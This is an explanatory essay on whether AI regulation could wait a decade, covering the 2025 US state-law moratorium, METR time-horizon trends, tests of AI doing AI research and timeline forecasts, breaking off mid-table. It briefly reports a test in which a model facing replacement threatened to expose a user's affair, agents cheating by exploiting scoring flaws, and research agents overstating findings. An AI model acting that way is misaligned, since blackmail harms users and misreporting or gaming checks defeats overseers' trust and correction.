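# Could AI policy wait ten years? Forecasts of transformative AI, biological and loss-of-control risks, and the cost of delay

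## The argument that a decade is too long to wait

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagree about how soon AI needs binding rules, and much of the disagreement is about what AI may be able to do within ten years. Some forecasters see a substantial chance that by then it will have changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If such AI could also help people make biological weapons, or act outside human control, a government that waits ten years for better evidence may not make rules until after the harm has happened. Others answer that rules written now would be based on guesswork and would hold back a useful technology. In 2025 the United States Congress came fairly close to passing a law that would have made states wait ten years to regulate AI.

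### The 2025 moratorium proposal

The proposal began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose Republican majority put it into that year's budget bill in May. Under the text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), no state or local government could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. This is called preemption, in which a national law stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The ban applied to both existing and future laws. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, general laws that treat AI like any other product with a comparable function, and provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

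The House passed the whole bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. All 215 votes in favor came from Republicans, according to the tally in the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, May 21st, 2025* (2025), and one more Republican voted present. The bill also covered taxes and immigration, so the margin is a poor measure of members' views on AI.

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps non-budgetary policy out of this kind of bill, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors still opposed it. Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the period to five years and exempt certain state laws, but the deal collapsed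 during an all-night voting session. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

Tillis cast the only dissenting vote, so even Cruz voted to strike the provision. The 99 votes don't show that senators had been won over to any view about transformative technology. Blackburn had worried about children online and about artists whose voices and faces AI can copy. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the statement that accompanied the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

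The sponsors said they did not want ten years without rules. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported that Guthrie, the House committee's chairman, traced the language to Representative Jay Obernolte of California and members of the House AI Task Force, and said that the country needed a national standard. Obernolte told the committee that Congress should write that standard and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years" (Hendrix, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025). The following February he called the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). There is some reason to believe him, but the bill contained no clause that would have lifted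 the moratorium once Congress passed a national law, so ending it early would have depended on a later Congress.

Cruz made a more ambitious case. At a hearing on 8 May, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he held up the internet tax moratorium of 1998 as a model, credited light regulation with the boom that followed, and said that America had to beat China. He described the tax moratorium as lasting ten years, but the original act ran for three and Congress renewed it several times. He also asked his witnesses about a ten-year "learning period", a phrase that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had used a year earlier. Thierer's version would have limited burdensome new federal mandates as well as state laws. In a statement circulated in the committee's *ICYMI*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute summarized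 the underlying reasoning, saying that the pause "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast."

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded in the *New York Times* in June 2025, while the Senate was still considering the measure. He wrote that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years" and that "in 10 years, all bets are off."

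The two-year claim is that AI could bring fundamental change by June 2027. Amodei gave no probability for this and did not define fundamental change. The ten-year claim, that nobody can reliably predict AI that far ahead, is easier to accept. Someone who thinks AI in 2035 will most likely be an ordinary technology can still agree that the future is too uncertain to set policy that far in advance.

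Amodei granted that the sponsors' motives were understandable, since a patchwork of state laws could burden companies and weaken the country's position against China. He objected to combining a ban on state action with "no national policy as a backstop", which he called the worst of both worlds. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he wanted a federal transparency standard instead. AI developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models and publish those policies, the steps they planned to take against the risks, and what they did after seeing test results. Congress could use the disclosures to decide whether more was needed. States could pass similarly narrow laws in the meantime, and the national standard would supersede them.

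Critics pointed out that the head of an established AI company may gain from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* shares that suspicion, but it also quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute calling national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". He objected to having fifty state versions of it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute added that the leading state bills went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and in some cases criminal penalties. So Amodei and at least one of his critics wanted much the same federal law, and the open question between them was what states should be free to do until it existed.

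### Terms and premises

The op-ed compresses an argument that is easier to test when spelled out, and it needs a few definitions.

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Because the first is defined by its effects and the second by its abilities, they can arrive at different times. Companies and public services might take years to reorganize around AGI after it exists, and a narrower system that was extraordinarily good at scientific research might transform the world without being able to do most office jobs. Surveys often ask about one or the other, or about something in between, and a forecast of AGI is not a forecast of transformative AI.

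*Biological misuse* means the deliberate use of AI to help make or spread a harmful biological agent. It excludes laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot readily stop. In his op-ed, Amodei described a test in which an Anthropic model, facing replacement, threatened to expose a user's affair. Mittelsteadt called the test "very contrived" and said that a person can simply turn such a system off. He is right that this was not a loss of control as defined here, because people could readily stop the system, but the test may still be evidence of how a model would behave where switching it off was harder. A safety framework from Anthropic similarly counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring as a critical incident only if it happens outside a test designed to draw out that behavior.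 The framework gives priority to biological weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber operations, and automated research and development.

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is a substantial chance of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Serious biological or loss-of-control danger may come with it or before it.
3. Protective measures take years to put in place and are hard to add afterwards.
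4. Therefore a ten-year wait is too long.

Premise 1 is a forecast, so the evidence for it is indirect. Steady growth in the length and difficulty of the tasks that AI completes would support it, as would models of how computing power and research effort turn into capability, and the judgment of forecasters with good records. A lasting stall in measured progress would count against it, as would evidence that high test scores translate into little useful work. Disagreement among experts would not by itself count against it, because a forecaster who is very unsure about the date must still give the early years some probability.

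The premise was also less contested in 2025 than the dispute suggests. Cruz opened his hearing by saying that AI had "unleashed a new global industrial revolution". Politicians make such claims freely, but taken literally, this one is close to the definition of transformative AI. Cruz concluded from it that regulation should be light.

Testing premise 2 for biological misuse requires experiments that measure *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they had before. The premise gains support if novices with AI can carry out difficult laboratory steps that novices with a search engine cannot, and loses support if the need for materials and hands-on skill still stops them. *Reason* replied to Amodei that knowledge has always served both cures and weapons. That is true, but it doesn't settle how large the uplift is or whether defenders gain as much. For loss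 of control, the evidence comes from tests and real incidents, and the hard part is judging how far behavior in a staged test predicts behavior elsewhere.

The record of past lawmaking bears on premise 3, but opponents of the 2025 moratorium interpret it differently. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that lawmakers had stalled on social media safeguards for a decade. The Center for American Progress argued that in the early internet years Congress often moved once it had concrete evidence of a conflict that needed resolving. If Congress reliably did that, waiting would do less harm. The budget bill went from committee text to the president's signature in under two months, but it used a procedure that the Byrd Rule closes to most safety legislation. Even after a law passes, agencies have to hire people and write standards. Some steps also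 cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, no later law can recall every copy.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if acting early does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. Bad rules can delay medicines or entrench large companies, and legislatures seldom repeal them quickly. Much of the serious case for waiting rests on disputing this unstated premise, and people who argue for waiting can accept much of the other three.

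### Why the median date matters less than it seems

Forecasters often summarize their views with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The argument can hold even if the median is more than ten years away. Similarly, a town has good reason to build a levee if the chance of a flood this decade is large enough, given the damage it would do, to justify the cost, even if that chance is below 50%.

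The *lead time* of a protective measure, the years between proposing it and having it work, determines which years a delay leaves unprotected. Suppose the lead time is three years. Protection starts in year 3 if work begins now and in year 13 if work begins after a ten-year wait, so the wait adds exposure to anything that goes wrong between those dates. A hypothetical forecaster might give transformative AI a 5 percent chance of arriving by year 3, 30 percent by year 10 and 38 percent by year 13. This forecaster's median is after year 13, but the forecast still implies a 33 percent chance that the technology arrives between years 3 and 13.

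The same arithmetic weakens the case for starting slow measures now if AI moves extremely fast. A catastrophe in year 2 would strike before the measure worked under either policy, so it is a reason to start now only if a quicker measure is available. Amodei's two-year claim, taken alone, therefore supports things a government can do within months. The case against waiting ten years to start slower measures depends more on the risk of a catastrophe in the middle of the range, roughly years 3 to 13 in this example.

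### What people mean by waiting

People in the 2025 debate used the same language of pauses and vacuums for three policies that can come apart.

The moratorium would have barred state laws on AI but left general law in place. Thierer stressed that product liability, civil rights law and rules against deceptive practices would still apply to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) replied that the broad wording could remove many state safeguards with no federal ones to replace them. Most of the state laws under discussion dealt with issues such as deepfakes and automated hiring, so suspending them would have done little directly to raise the risk of a pandemic or of an AI system beyond control. The moratorium would have affected those risks more by blocking any laws states might have passed to address them before 2035.

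Passing no binding national law is a separate choice, which Congress can make by doing nothing. The sponsors said they wanted such a law, but their opponents doubted that Congress would pass one. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier later argued in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that Congress's inaction had left the states as the only effective way to regulate AI. A presidential order reopened the fight over state laws in December 2025, and Obernolte released a bipartisan draft of a national framework in June 2026.

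A government can also fail to build protective capacity: staff who can test advanced models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stocks of protective equipment, and practiced emergency plans. Much of this requires money and people more than regulation of AI companies, and it can proceed under a moratorium. Section 43201 itself set aside $500 million for the Commerce Department, partly to strengthen the security of federal computer systems with AI. The argument from lead time is especially strong here, because equipment and trained staff can take years to assemble and the usual objection that rules smother innovation hardly applies to them. The argument is weaker against a bar on state laws that never dealt with catastrophic risk.

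*Slowing AI* means reducing the rate at which capabilities advance, which is different from any of these choices. A law that makes developers publish their test results may leave that rate almost unchanged, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow AI without any new law. In his op-ed, Amodei opposed policy delay but also asked government to "ensure we make rapid progress"; he supported making it easier to build AI infrastructure at home, along with limits on chip exports to China. Some rules would slow development, and Cruz feared that state rules would. A slower pace would give legislators more time before the danger arrived, so a given policy delay would do less harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay, Amodei was still writing about political institutions that move far more slowly than the technology. Either faster institutions or slower AI development can narrow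 that gap.

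## Measured progress and what it implies if it continues

How risky a ten-year wait looks depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls below a stated level, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses time horizons in its own model, calls the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" in a statement quoted by *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer. Any flaw in the measure therefore carries over into some of the most widely read forecasts.

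### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate instead. All the tasks are self-contained, and software can check the results.

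METR then runs AI agents, meaning models set up to use tools and work through many steps, on the same tasks, with about six separate attempts at each. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. In its simplest form the curve is

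p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours, and a smaller *b* makes the gap wider.

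An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

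### The trend, and why it is getting harder to measure

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. That rise over twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the reported trend, but this estimate uses only two points, and METR changed the tasks between them.

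The tests have become too easy to measure the strongest models well. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models failed few of its tasks. That makes the horizon hard to estimate, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on its capabilities.

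Longer tasks help, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist labor, on top of the work of designing the tasks. METR has also had trouble with randomized trials that compare how fast developers work with and without AI. Some developers refused to join or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a poor measure of how fast they worked.

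The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that is still untested.

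Another reanalysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), refitted results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early doublings therefore required less improvement in AI than they appeared to. Outside that range the relationship was close to linear, which is mildly reassuring for extrapolations from 27 hours, although even the longest tasks tested were far shorter than the lengths that matter for those extrapolations.

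### Extending the trend to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is about 74 times the 27-hour starting point, or 6.2 doublings. At the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, public models would reach a one-year horizon in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At the older pace of seven months it would take 43 months, and at a much slower twelve months it would take 75, which is early 2033. The date would be more than ten years away only if the doubling time averaged over 19 months, more than five times its present value. An error of 2.3 times in the starting point would add or remove 1.2 doublings, which is only about four months at the current pace.

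For ordinary work, however, the starting point may be off by much more than that. In November OpenAI published figures on how its own researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Three hours is therefore a fair guess at the 50% horizon for this work.

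Naam (2026) drew a harsher conclusion from the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam's extension of the METR trend gave the best models in September a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. The table extrapolates from each of these starting points.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 | Months at 12 |
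|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success, METR's new tasks | 6.2 | 22 | 43 | 75 |
| 3 hours at about 50%, OpenAI research tasks | 9.4 | 34 | 66 | 113 |
| 12 minutes at 80%, OpenAI's internal work as compared by Naam | 13.3 | 48 | 93 | 159 |

Only the last cell lies beyond ten years, but it is worth taking seriously because Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest. But four months is a short time to judge a trend, and Naam's comparison relies on a weak step, converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR hours. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents may also have been impossible for anyone. Naam's critique weakens forecasts for 2028 more than it weakens the claim that a one-year horizon could arrive by 2036.

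### What a long horizon would leave out

A model that succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person a year would be very useful, but it could still fall short of AGI. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. An experienced employee who knows the code and the customers may finish the same work much faster, so a model that matches the newcomer may not match that employee.

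A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, but it expects the trend there to be similar. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, shows how far a model's best performance can differ from its consistent performance. The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required the right answer across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Small error rates add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with no chance to correct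 itself, completes all twenty steps of a task only 54% of the time.

The trend also comes mostly from software tasks. When METR applied its method to other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its ordinary interface, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for a recent acceleration and found it concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields, a computer can check answers, which makes them well suited to *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and reward.

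METR's November report therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, METR's researchers scored new evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that are hard to score is slow, but Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement.

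Epoch AI has come closest to testing ordinary office work, by giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If a model does two-thirds of a job, someone still has to find and finish the rest, which helps explain why the economic effect of AI has grown more slowly than its test scores.

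### Tests of AI doing AI research

Using AI to do AI research could matter more than any other use. If AI does the research that produces the next, stronger AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, progress could speed up even if AI still fell short at graphic design or office work. Several groups tested AI's ability to do this research in 2026, and their results differ considerably.

The most favorable result comes from *TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, which tests how well AI models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill could not decide the result. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This measure of efficiency has doubled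 about every three months since December 2025.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models a harder problem. They picked a recent human-devised training method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to invent something as good. The models had a week and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, and because they already knew of it, their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. The test also set a high bar, since it used a single published method and researchers tend to publish the methods that work. Many human researchers given the same time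 and budget would probably not have matched it either.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

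The agents did all the engineering without help, and their ideas resembled those of the human authors, but their judgment was poor. They tested the ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Dozens of rounds of automated review never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures. There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low.

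These results are more compatible than they seem. TasteVal measures how efficiently a model answers a defined question, whereas an agent running a whole project also has to notice when its approach is failing and start again. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model Kirgis and colleagues used. METR (2026) later judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

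AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which researchers used one of two Claude models to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is the gain from a newer model over an older one, on a single task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

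The largest claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

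A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in effective research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that computing power supplies part of the progress, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments matter equally in finding them, output rises only with the square root of labor, so labor would have to grow four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, although people's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence. If the true acceleration were at the low end of METR's range, the implied effect on labor would be far smaller.

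### Computing power and its limits

Companies have sustained this progress partly by buying more computing power. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, but Epoch AI expects that growth to slow (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, 2026).

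Growth of 2.5-fold a year cannot plausibly last until 2036, when quarterly sales would be more than 9,000 times today's. The International Energy Agency projects that data centers' electricity use will grow only about 16% a year, roughly doubling from 2025 to about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI can take a larger share of that electricity, and chips can do more computation with each unit, but both gains have limits. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) also lists delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Money may run short sooner, since the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, as reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

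Limits on training methods could also slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January update, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it had become a large part, so the essay predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or almost exactly tenfold a year.

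Most of these limits would take effect over several years, but the fastest extrapolation assumes that the trend holds for less than two. The chips and buildings it depends on have mostly been ordered already. A forecaster who expects computing power to drive progress should therefore give each of the next few years a higher chance of a major advance than each year of the mid-2030s.

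## Models of how and when transformative AI could arrive

To predict when transformative AI will arrive by extending a trend, forecasters must decide what level of ability would transform the world and whether the trend will change when AI starts doing AI research. Timeline models express those decisions as numbers. Most estimate how capable AI must become to reach a milestone, project the inputs that make it more capable, and find the year in which those inputs will be sufficient. Modelers usually enter each quantity as a range and run the calculation thousands of times, which gives a probability for each year rather than a single date.

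### Computing power as a yardstick

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built the model that shaped much of the later debate. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), she used biology to estimate roughly how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, and all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution performed perhaps 10^41. Cotra's estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain fell between these extremes. They depended heavily on how long the network would have to act before receiving feedback on whether it had succeeded, which could be seconds or years.

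Three trends then determine when a developer can afford the computation. In Cotra's central case, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Between 2025 and 2040, cheaper hardware multiplies the effective computation a developer can buy by 64, better algorithms by about 64, and higher spending by 181. Together they multiply it by roughly 740,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude. The biological anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, so the date depended heavily on the weight Cotra gave each one.

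Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought shorter training tasks might be enough, and that AI able to automate research could be transformative before it could do everything else. At least one of the trends has also moved much faster than she assumed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that training algorithms improve about threefold a year, which halves the computation needed every eight months.

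Cotra projected the trends separately from AI's own abilities, so AI could not speed them up in her model. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, more computation and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including hardware and software research. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half. Hardware and algorithms then improve faster, and AI can take on still more tasks. Davidson's median estimate was that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. This feedback matters for policy because it shortens the time between clear warning signs and the arrival of transformative AI, even if it barely changes when AI first becomes useful.

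### The AI Futures Model

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast to use this feedback. It describes a fictional company that automates coding and then, over the course of 2027, reaches *superintelligence*, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater effect over the next decade than the industrial revolution had. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

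Several of the same people then built AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main early milestone is the *automated coder*, AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company could still employ engineers at that point.

The model measures progress in *effective compute*, the amount of computing power that developers would need to match a given AI system using today's training methods. A developer can raise it by buying more chips or by finding better methods. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises, slowly at first and then quickly. The model combines the work of human engineers and AI agents into total coding labor. More coding labor lets researchers run more and better experiments, and successful experiments improve the methods, which raises effective compute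 again. Better AI also has better *research taste*, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. In the model, the automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the level that this milestone requires.

Nobody has seen an automated coder, so the forecasters have to estimate how capable one would need to be. At first they used METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, for example, assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, then cut that to one year after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged a serious weakness in this method. It is unclear which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does.

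They therefore added two other methods, one of which uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have and convert that into a score on the index. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

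The method they trust most uses the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so they subtract one to isolate AI's contribution and assume that this contribution grows exponentially. If *u* is the speed-up now, *U* is the speed-up at which AI counts as an automated coder, and *d* is the doubling time of *u* − 1, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

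Kokotajlo's median values were a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for AI's contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1. That contribution must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, it would reach 19 in May 2028.

Changing the final speed-up to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, but the starting speed-up matters more. METR's trials with developers found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which are probably underestimates because of who declined to take part. The model puts the milestone in May 2029 if the starting speed-up is 1.2, and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04. With Kokotajlo's other values, the milestone would be more than ten years away only if the doubling time exceeded 28 months.

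The evidence for a five-month doubling time is thin. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much they had sped up, by a factor of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened that to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. The forecasters argue that if staff exaggerated consistently, the growth rate would still be about right. But the earlier figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method.

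All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs and all three methods draw on the same recent period of rapid progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

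### How the forecasts moved

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved the date earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents. The table gives their forecasts for the automated coder.

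| Forecaster | Median in December 2025 | Median in April 2026 | Median in August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
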